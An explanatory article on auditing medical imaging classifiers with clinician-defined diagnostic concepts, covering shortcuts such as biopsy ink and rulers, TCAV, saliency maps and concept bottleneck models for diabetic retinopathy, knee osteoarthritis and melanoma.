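# Auditing medical imaging models with clinician-defined diagnostic concepts

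## What it means to audit a model with diagnostic criteria

An audit of a medical imaging model is a systematic test of which features its predictions depend on. Doctors diagnose from images using named visible signs, called diagnostic criteria, such as a blue-white veil over a mole or a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina. Researchers can test whether a model relies on these criteria or on things no doctor would count as evidence, such as a ruler at the edge of the picture. A concept is any named visual property that an audit tests for, whether a diagnostic criterion or a ruler.

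Purple ink is a well-documented example of the second sort. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion to show where to take the biopsy, and the ink appears in the photograph. In the 12,563 clinical photographs used in *Global Saliency* (2019), ink appears in 58% of the melanoma images, 48% of the mole images and 74% of the images of basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. A model trained on such photographs can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

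*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a direct test on a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. With ink, specificity, the share of harmless moles that the model correctly passes, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the model catches, rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of one melanoma. Cropping out the ink brought specificity to 97.2%, higher than in the unmarked photographs, so the surrounding skin may have been raising melanoma scores even without ink. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common around melanomas in the training images, which would explain the effect, but the experiment shows only that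 the ink changed the predictions.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

An image classifier is a neural network that turns pixel values into a score for each diagnosis. During training, an algorithm compares the scores for each image with the image's label, "melanoma" or "benign", and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The label applies to the whole image and does not show which pixels contain the disease, so using any feature that correlates with the label will reduce the error.

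A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so predictions based on it may fail on other data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. Shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the original labels equally well, so testing on images with the same layout could not show which of these the network had learned to use.

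Medical developers usually test a model on images set aside at random from the collection they train on. If ink accompanies melanoma in the training images, it accompanies melanoma in the test images too, so using the ink as a shortcut raises the model's score. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two melanomas scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three moles scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The melanoma has the higher score in five of the six melanoma–mole pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

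Suppose ink adds 0.3 to a score. If only the melanomas carry ink, their scores rise to 1.0 and 0.7, the melanoma scores higher in all six pairs, and the AUROC rises to 1, although the model is no better at recognising melanoma. If every image carries ink, all five scores rise equally and the AUROC stays at 0.83. But a clinic needs a cut-off, and at 0.45 false alarms rise from one mole to two. Similarly, in the gentian violet experiment, the AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 while false alarms more than tripled.

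### The criteria

For melanoma, the ABCDE rule lists signs visible to the naked eye: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter above about 6 mm, and evolution (change over time). A single photograph cannot show evolution, and it shows diameter only if something in the frame gives the scale. Often that is a ruler, but as *CAMEO* (2026) explains, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so the presence of a ruler correlates with malignancy whatever the lesion looks like.

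The seven-point checklist is used in dermoscopy, which uses a lit magnifying lens to show structures beneath the skin's surface. Three major criteria count two points each: an atypical pigment network (an uneven brown mesh), a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area) and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. Four minor criteria count one point each: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches of pigment, and regression structures (pale or speckled areas where the lesion has faded). Under the original scoring, a total of three or more points suggests melanoma.

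Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, has a five-level grading scale based on lesions that an ophthalmologist can locate and count.

| Grade | Findings in the retina |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No abnormality |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only (tiny bulges in small blood vessels) |
| 2, moderate | More than microaneurysms, for instance some haemorrhages or hard exudates (yellow fatty deposits), but less than grade 3 |
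| 3, severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, beaded veins in at least two, or abnormal small vessels within the retina in at least one |
| 4, proliferative | Growth of new blood vessels, or bleeding into or just behind the gel that fills the eye |

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 by bony spurs, narrowing of the gap between the bones, hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage, and deformity. On chest radiographs, pneumonia appears as a pale, hazy or solid area in the lung. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) leaves a thin line at the lung's edge with no vessel markings beyond it. Fluid around the lung blunts the sharp angle between the diaphragm and ribs.

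Experts do not always agree on whether a sign is present, and raw agreement overstates their consistency when a sign is rare. Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning full agreement. Suppose two dermatologists check 100 images for a blue-white veil. Both report a veil in the same 20 images, neither reports one in 60, and each reports one in 10 images where the other does not. They agree on 80% of the images. Each reports a veil 30% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. With a rarer sign, each might report it in five images, but never the same five. They would then agree on 90% of the images, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

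### What a saliency map leaves open

To find out what a classifier uses, researchers often start with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced one prediction. These maps can work well for a small object in a fixed place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on images with a planted marker. The model outperforms an ordinary one when the marker is present, but its performance collapses without it. On marked images, the peak of a plain saliency map falls on the marker 96% of the time, and the peak of Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heat map, does so 100% of the time.

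Diagnostic criteria are harder to audit with maps that highlight parts of an image, because many criteria are properties rather than objects. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, note that the overall brightness of an image does not belong to any particular set of pixels. The same is true of a colour cast from the camera or the lighting. They add that even a map that picks out one object cannot show which characteristic of the object matters. If a map highlights a mole, the model could be using the mole's pigment network, its colour or merely its size.

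Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in hand radiographs. They trained networks to estimate bone age after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of children before puberty. An ideal map would mark only the planted feature. For the tag, maps from four methods came fairly close, with similarities to the ideal of 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. Every method did poorly on the blur. Maps from models that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61 when the image contained a tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the auditor also knows what maps from a sound model look like.

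The maps also gave no reliable warning when the auditor had no image containing the planted feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect shortcuts nobody has specified. Pooling results across images also helps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank the regions of an image by their average importance over a whole test set. They then compare the audited model's ranking with those of a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict an attribute such as the patient's sex. On chest radiographs and brain scans, this comparison could separate localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. The method still only ranks regions, so a clinician has to work out what property in those regions the model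 is using.

A map can also mark a lesion while the classifier relies on something else. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, scored maps for 1,345 mammogram views containing cancer. The Grad-CAM peak fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts, where pale tissue can hide a tumour, compared with 58% of other views. The maps alone could not show whether the maps or the classifiers caused the difference, so Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score dropped. The score dropped less in dense breasts, so the classifiers were making less use of the cancer there.

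### Ways to run an audit

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) lists the questions an auditor wants answered: which shortcuts the model uses, which images they affect, where they appear in those images and how they relate to the real evidence. Different audits answer different questions from this list.

Probing examines the internals of a finished model. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. The auditor runs images with and without a concept through the model, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary. The auditor then calculates, for each image of a class, whether a small step along the CAV would raise the model's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it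 would, so if the step raises the "severe" score for 80 of 100 severe retinas, the TCAV score is 0.8. A CAV can represent texture or colour as easily as an object, but the auditor has to think of the concept first. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but detected the blur poorly even when it was listed. When the list held only clinical concepts, the scores for sound and faulty models were similar. A concept's name can also be misleading. In a recent multimodal model, Janizek and colleagues found that a CAV named for small bleeds in the skin responded to biopsy ink.

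An auditor can instead change the image and watch the output, without examining the model's internals. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, did this with the coloured calibration charts that appeared in 46% of the benign images in their skin collection and in none of the malignant ones. Pasting a chart beside malignant lesions cut their classifier's sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191. This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the charts, since nothing else in the picture changed, but an unfamiliar edit can disturb a model for other reasons. A model retrained on images with the charts painted out had never seen one, yet pasting one in still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Hiding a feature can also leave traces of it. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) points out that a box drawn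 over a lesion still reveals the lesion's size, which is one of the ABCDE signs. A more open-ended version uses a second network to generate counterfactual images, which are realistic copies altered so that the model changes its prediction. Physicians then describe what differs between the copies, so nobody has to name the feature beforehand.

Comparing errors across groups of images requires only the model's outputs and good annotations. The auditor sorts the images by a concept, such as the presence of a ruler or the patient's skin tone, and compares the error rates. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, cite the best-known chest example, models that detect a collapsed lung less accurately in patients who do not yet have a chest drain. The method's weakness is that the groups also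 differ in other ways, which can explain part of a gap. Jaheen found that cancers in dense breasts were more often calcifications, which Grad-CAM maps located less well in any breast. Adjusting for this and similar differences shrank the 14-point gap in hits between dense and less dense breasts to under 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The auditing dataset, meaning the images used in the audit, can also mislead. Janizek and colleagues imagine a sound pneumonia model and a hospital where a marker in the corner of the film happens to accompany pneumonia. The model's predictions there will correlate with the marker even though removing it would not change them.

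Much of the work on skin therefore depends on a few public image collections and their annotations:

- ISIC, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, is the largest public collection of dermoscopic images. In its 2019 challenge set of 25,331 images, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found 621 with ink marks, 3,445 with rulers and 9,187 with dark corners.
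- Fitzpatrick17k holds about 17,000 ordinary clinical photographs from two online atlases, with labels for the skin condition and for skin tone on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale.
- DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images) holds 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and deliberate coverage of dark as well as light skin.
- SkinCon adds dermatologists' annotations of 48 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" or "ulcer", to images from Fitzpatrick17k and DDI.

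All these audits examine a model that was trained without restrictions on which image features it could use. The alternative is to constrain the model from the start, as in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then predicts the diagnosis from them.

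## Diabetic retinopathy: grading models tested against retinal lesions

Diabetic retinopathy suits a concept audit because several public collections of retinal photographs include experts' outlines of the lesions used for grading. An auditor can therefore collect photographs with and without haemorrhages, for instance, and measure whether a grading model responds to the difference. A widely used method for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced TCAV and used a retinopathy model as its medical example.

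### From example images to a score

Computing a CAV requires two sets of example images, one with the concept and one without. The second is often a random sample. Neither set has to come from the training data, and Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures were sometimes enough for an everyday concept such as arms.

At the chosen layer, $l$, each image $x$ produces activations $f_l(x)$. If the layer has 1,000 units, each image becomes a point in 1,000-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds the boundary between the two sets of points. The original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). The CAV, $v$, is perpendicular to this boundary, has length 1 and points towards the side with the concept.

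The layer encodes the concept if the classifier also separates images it was not fitted to. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a concept from using it to make a prediction. Some retinal studies address only encoding. For example, *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that internal dimensions of a general-purpose retinal model correlate with signs of age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease. A grading model that receives those dimensions as input might still ignore them.

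To measure use, the auditor turns to the rest of the network, which converts the activations into a raw score $h_{l,k}$ for each class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one image, is the rate at which this raw score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

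The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the raw score rises with each activation, and its dot product with the CAV gives the rate in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the images in the class, $X_k$, for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two units, the CAV for haemorrhages is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains five photographs of severe retinopathy.

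| Photograph | Gradient | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. If the first three gradients were a hundredth of their size, their derivatives would be 0.006, 0.008 and 0.02, and the TCAV score would still be 0.6. But the average derivative would drop from 0.54 to −0.13, so a step towards haemorrhages would, on average, lower the severe score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the TCAV score depends only on the sign of the derivatives and that an auditor could use a measure that includes magnitude.

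Counting signs also makes the score unstable. A different sample of example images gives a slightly different CAV. If the CAV were (0.28, 0.96), the fourth derivative would change from −0.2 to 0.2 and the score would rise to 0.8. Schnoor and colleagues show that more example images do not fix this when a concept has no real influence, because the derivatives stay near zero and their signs remain close to random even as the CAV stabilizes. They propose replacing each count of 0 or 1 with a smooth value, $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A derivative near zero then counts as about half. With $\alpha = 1$, the five photographs in the table give 0.64, and the version with shrunken gradients gives 0.45.

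The derivative is also limited for graded diseases because it measures the change in only one class's raw score. A step towards haemorrhages might raise the score for mild disease by 0.2 and the score for moderate disease by 0.5. The photograph would then count as evidence that haemorrhages push the network towards a grade of mild, even though the step moves it towards moderate.

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random images each time. They discard the concept if a two-sided t-test finds that the mean score does not differ significantly from 0.5. A concept that passes has a stable effect, but the effect may not come from the lesion the concept is named after. If every photograph with microaneurysms also contains haemorrhages, the CAV can reflect either lesion in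 all 500 runs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement, and adds that a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

### A first test on a retinopathy model

Before testing TCAV on retinal images, Kim and colleagues tested it on networks whose reliance on a concept they could estimate independently. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores followed this estimate closely. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV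 when the concept is a printed word that the auditor already suspects, but less so when it is a microaneurysm, which is far smaller and looks much like the lesions around it.

Kim and colleagues report high scores for the criteria relevant to grade 4 of the retinopathy scale and a low score for a "non-diagnostic" concept. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), which spells out the abbreviations in their figure, the relevant criteria were laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye, and new vessels with fibrous tissue. The non-diagnostic concept was beading of the veins.

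Venous beading is a criterion for grade 3, so it was a useful comparison for telling the two most severe grades apart. It did not test whether the model used something unrelated to disease, such as the make of camera. Laser scars are also an awkward criterion because they come from treatment. An ophthalmologist reasonably infers from them that the eye once had proliferative disease, but a model that relied on them would do best on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

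At grade 1 (mild disease), the concept for microaneurysms scored high, as it should. So did HMA (normally short for haemorrhages and microaneurysms together), which appears more often at grade 2 (moderate disease). The model also tended to grade mild disease as moderate, and the doctor whom the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to put less weight on HMA at grade 1. The high HMA score is consistent with the over-grading, but only weak evidence of what causes it. The score shows that a step towards HMA raised the raw score for mild disease. Over-grading requires the raw score for moderate disease to end up higher, which the grade 1 score does not measure. The researchers also did not remove the lesions from any photographs to see whether the over-grading stopped.

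The evidence was also limited in other ways. The retinal results take up four short paragraphs and one figure, and only one doctor commented on them. Kim and colleagues don't report the rate of over-grading or the number of photographs used to build each retinal CAV.

### Six lesions across the grades

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a much fuller version of the test. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on more than 33,800 photographs from four public collections. They then audited it for six lesions:

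- microaneurysms
- haemorrhages
- hard exudates
- soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches, also called cotton-wool spots)
- intraretinal microvascular abnormalities, or IRMA (the abnormal small vessels that count towards grade 3)
- new vessels

For each lesion, the researchers used 45 photographs that showed it and 45 that did not, and took the activations from the last block before the output. They balanced the other lesions between the two sets so that a CAV for haemorrhages, for example, would be less likely to reflect accompanying exudates. They drew 20 different negative sets per lesion for the significance test and computed the scores on 50 randomly chosen test photographs from each grade.

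Most of the results matched the grading scale. Microaneurysms ranked highest at grade 1, where they should be the only abnormality. At grade 3, every lesion except new vessels scored high. At grade 4, new vessels ranked highest, followed by hard exudates and haemorrhages. However, the result for new vessels is based on few images. Only 49 photographs in all the collections had outlines of new vessels, and 45 of those were used as positive examples. They came from FGADR, one of the four collections used to train the network, so the network had probably trained on most of them.

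Unexpectedly, IRMA ranked highest at grade 2, above soft exudates and microaneurysms. Storås and Sundgaard re-examined the photographs and found IRMA in several labeled grade 2. They concluded that the network's association of IRMA with moderate disease was reasonable given these labels, and that it could partly explain why the network graded several severe cases as moderate. If so, the audit revealed a conflict in the data, because clear IRMA in even one quadrant should make the grade severe. Graders who disagreed about faint vessels could have caused this conflict.

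The explanation is plausible, but the researchers found it after seeing the result and did not retrain the network without the conflicting photographs. TCAV's one-class limitation is another possible explanation. A step towards IRMA may have raised the raw score for grade 3 even more than the raw score for grade 2. If so, the network could be using the lesion correctly despite the high TCAV score at grade 2.

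When lesions are small, a CAV built from whole photographs may mostly reflect the background. Storås and Sundgaard repeated the audit after masking out the area around the lesions, and the results did not differ significantly. This offers limited reassurance, because they kept each masked image at least 520 pixels on a side, so the mask removed very little from low-resolution photographs.

All six concepts were lesions, so the audit could confirm that the network was sensitive to evidence of disease but could not reveal whether it also used a shortcut. The network could have learned to recognise a photograph's collection by its colours or camera and used that to help predict the grade, since 73% of photographs in the largest collection show no retinopathy, compared with 5% in FGADR. Storås and Sundgaard removed the black borders and adjusted the contrast of every photograph, which may have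 weakened such cues, but they tested no concept for camera or collection. They compared the scores with the published grading scale and left evaluation by ophthalmologists to future work.

### Correcting the lesions by hand

Storås and Sundgaard also built concept bottleneck models for the same task, using logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) to turn the predicted lesions into a grade. Only FGADR had both grades and outlines of all six lesions, so they trained the six-lesion model on that collection alone. A four-lesion version left out IRMA and new vessels, so it could also use three more collections.

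Plain accuracy is misleading here because about 68% of the photographs in the combined collections are grade 0, so a model that always predicted "no retinopathy" would be right that often. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct in each grade, would be only 20%.

| Model | Combined test set: accuracy / balanced | FGADR test set: accuracy / balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 81.2% / 62.3% | 66.7% / 55.2% |
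| Bottleneck, four lesions | 71.9% / 44.8% | 52.9% / 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six lesions | 24.8% / 39.9% | 55.0% / 56.0% |
| Six lesions, errors corrected on all images | – | 54.0% / 59.0% |
| Six lesions, errors corrected on misgraded images only | – | 64.6% / 69.4% |

On the combined test set, the six-lesion model did far worse than the unrestricted network. It had also trained on a small fraction of the data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the bottleneck alone. On FGADR's own test images, the two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

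The last two rows show the results after the researchers corrected the model's lesion predictions. Wherever the model was wrong about a lesion, they replaced the lesion's value with a typical value for "present" or "absent", and the logistic regression then produced a new grade. For example, the model had graded one grade 4 photograph as grade 3 because it missed the new vessels, and correcting that lesion corrected the grade. When they did this only for photographs the model had misgraded, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.4%.

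No clinic could reproduce that figure, because choosing which photographs to correct requires already knowing the right grade. When the researchers corrected the lesions in every photograph, balanced accuracy reached only 59.0%, and plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%, so accurate lesion information must have made many correct grades wrong. One likely reason is that the haemorrhage criterion for severe disease is a count, which a "present" or "absent" value cannot express. Replacing the model's original values with typical ones may have erased some information about quantity.

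### Newer models and the search for shortcuts

Graph-based models are designed to recover some of the information that a plain bottleneck loses. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, use the fact that lesions occur together in patterns that depend on the grade. For each grade, they record how often each pair of lesions appears together. If 60 of 100 moderate cases have both microaneurysms and haemorrhages, the link between those two lesions at that grade is 0.6. Given a new photograph, the model predicts a provisional grade and averages the links across grades, weighted by that prediction. It then updates its internal representation of each lesion over three rounds, using the representations of strongly linked lesions. From the updated representations, it predicts which lesions are present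 and, finally, the grade.

On 2,334 photographs from the DDR collection, the model reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for an ordinary bottleneck model and 81.3% for a network without a bottleneck. On MFIDDR, a collection of more than 34,000 photographs, the figures were 75.5%, 73.0% and 73.7%. Grading from lesions therefore need not reduce accuracy. Correcting the model's lesion predictions improved its grades, and correcting the grade improved its lesion predictions.

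That second effect is a problem for an auditor because the model's lesion predictions depend partly on its provisional grade, which it computes directly from the image without using lesions. If a camera artefact raised the provisional grade, the predicted lesions could shift to match. Agreement between lesions and grade is therefore weaker evidence that the lesions led to the grade.

The dependence is stronger in a version of the model that needs no lesion annotations. Xu and colleagues gave two commercial vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each training photograph along with its grade, then combined their descriptions with the output of a model that outlines lesions to create lesion labels. This version still reached 81.8% accuracy on DDR, but because its labels were made using the grade, they cannot serve as an independent check on it. The list of lesions also omits new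 vessels, the defining sign of grade 4. The experiments measure accuracy and the effect of corrections but do not test for shortcuts.

*ORBIT‐AMD*, a bottleneck model for macular degeneration, also uses no human annotation. A fixed image-processing pipeline estimates its concepts, such as the area of drusen (yellowish deposits under the retina), so any systematic error in the pipeline becomes part of the concept's definition.

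*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a retinopathy screening model that produces a map of evidence along with its prediction. The image patches with the strongest evidence usually contained lesions marked by three clinicians. However, these lesions included drusen, which are typical of macular degeneration and play no part in grading retinopathy, so a patch can contain a real abnormality and still be the wrong evidence for the diagnosis.

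In *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector*, Hassanpour, Oztoprak and colleagues (2024) changed the images instead. They pasted lesions onto sets of 50 healthy photographs and measured how much the model's activations changed. Pasting several haemorrhages shifted the activations by 0.10 on the paper's scale, and pasting a single cotton-wool spot shifted them by 0.03. Because the rest of each photograph stays the same, this method avoids much of the entanglement between lesions, although the edges of the pasted patches could cause some of the shift.

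Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, added irrelevant features to retinal photographs: a date and the logo of Britain's National Health Service. They audited two systems that identify concepts, a segmentation model and a vision-language model, rather than a model that grades disease. Using 40 photographs from four collections, they compared the regions behind each concept before and after the addition, on a scale where 1 means no change. The segmentation model's regions for blood vessels scored 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo added, while the vision-language model's regions for lesions scored 0.98 to 1.00 with a date added.

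Under one of the two weighting schemes, though, those stable regions matched the true lesion locations about as well as chance at best, with AUROCs from 0.06 to 0.52 across the four collections. An explanation that is unaffected by a logo may therefore still miss the lesions. The test was also coarse, since it divided each photograph into about seven regions and treated all lesions as a single concept.

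Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) report the most direct shortcut test on a retinopathy model in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They added artificial markers to photographs from the APTOS collection so that, during training, the marker always revealed whether the eye was healthy. At test time they swapped the markers between healthy and diseased eyes. They also tried to prevent the shortcut by adding a penalty during training whenever an image's activations pointed away from the concept vector for microaneurysms.

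To build that direction, they pasted patches with microaneurysms onto healthy retinas for the positive examples and patches of healthy tissue for the negative ones, so that both sets had the same pasted edges and differed mainly in the lesion. A classifier could barely separate the two sets when the patches in each example came from a single source photograph, but it did much better when they came from ten.

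The table gives balanced accuracy for four standard networks, with and without the penalty. With only two classes, chance is 50%.

| Network | Markers swapped: without / with penalty | No markers: without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% / 65.7% | 88.9% / 85.3% |
| Inception V3 | 18.0% / 49.1% | 79.7% / 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.8% / 31.5% | 75.3% / 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 14.6% / 16.8% | 84.8% / 82.3% |

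When the test markers matched the training markers, every network without the penalty scored above 97%, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. After the swap, all four fell below chance because they relied on the marker, which now indicated the wrong answer. The penalty lifted only DenseNet-121 above chance and barely affected ResNet-152, the largest of the four. It also lowered Inception V3's score on photographs without markers by 13 points. Results varied widely between runs, and Corbetta and colleagues report that the improvements for individual networks were not statistically significant.

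They also had trouble choosing the strength of the penalty. Tuning it on images that carried the training markers favoured settings that kept the shortcut, because the shortcut raised the score. They had to use settings from an experiment with simple geometric shapes instead. A developer who does not know about a shortcut would have no such experiment to use.

Corbetta and colleagues trained networks on APTOS without planted markers and tested them on five other collections. Balanced accuracy was 96.8% on APTOS but averaged 57.2% on the other collections, which suggests that natural retinal images also pose problems. The penalty raised the average on the other collections to 58.3%. Different cameras, patients or grading habits could each explain a drop of that size, but the researchers did not test which did.

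## Knee osteoarthritis and melanoma: models that must diagnose through named criteria

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, $g$, turns an image $x$ into concept values, such as scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing. The second, $f$, turns those values into a diagnosis. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so $f$ never receives the image. Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks and tested it on knee radiographs.

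Training requires images with both concept labels and a diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to do it:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the images and their concept labels, and separately fits $f$ to the concept labels and the diagnoses. In use, $f$ receives predicted concepts, although it learned from true ones.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the concept values that $g$ predicts.
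- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the error in the diagnosis plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts. With a small $\lambda$, training can distort the concepts if doing so improves the diagnosis.

An intervention means correcting a predicted concept so that $f$ recomputes the diagnosis, as Storås and Sundgaard did with retinal lesions. Suppose a severity score is the sum of a spur score and a narrowing score, and the model predicts 2 and 1, for a severity of 3. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and sets its score to 0, the severity falls to 1.

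### The knee experiment

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The models predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the usual 0-to-4 severity scale, with the two lowest grades merged. The ten concepts were bone spurs and hardening of the bone, each at four places around the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The researchers dropped eight rarer signs, such as cysts, because there were too few examples to learn from.

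Root mean square error measures average distance from the radiologists' grade, with extra weight on large mistakes. It was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. When the researchers tried to read the ten concepts from the ordinary network's activations after training, the average concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the bottleneck models. An auditor may therefore find these criteria harder to recover from a network without a bottleneck.

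The researchers tested interventions by replacing the models' predicted readings with the recorded ones, without involving a radiologist. They corrected the most helpful concepts first, in an order chosen on separate images. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent model did best, because its $f$ had learned from true readings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found an error of 0.16 on the same data when $f$ received all ten true readings. But in a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, corrections slightly increased the error.

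The way the concept labels were made probably inflated these results. Radiologists recorded spurs and hardening only for people with a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers set these eight concepts to zero. Any higher value therefore means that a radiologist had graded one of the person's knees as arthritic, so correcting a concept can give the model part of the answer. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from this. Also, only one radiologist assessed each of these concepts, and a second might have entered different corrections.

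### Whether a bottleneck keeps shortcuts out

A bottleneck model can use ink as a shortcut even if ink is not on the list of concepts. Although $f$ then has no direct access to ink, $g$ receives the whole image and can use any feature that helps predict a concept. If ink usually accompanies a blue-white veil in the training images, $g$ can learn to predict a veil from the ink.

Koh and colleagues tested this with photographs of 200 bird species. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a type of background assigned to its species, then reassigned the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for both the independent and joint models. On unaltered photographs, the ordinary network was more accurate, with an error of 17.5%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 19.9% for the joint model. The bottleneck reduced the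 harm from the shortcut but did not prevent it. The average error on individual concepts was also about twice as high as on unaltered photographs, which suggests that $g$ had learned to use the backgrounds, although the pasting itself may have contributed.

Koh and colleagues attribute the partial protection to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so $g$ was trained on black wings against many backgrounds. Medical criteria may offer less of this protection, because several of them point to the same disease. Ink that appears with melanoma will also tend to appear with veils, irregular streaks and atypical pigment networks. The researchers caution that robustness depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

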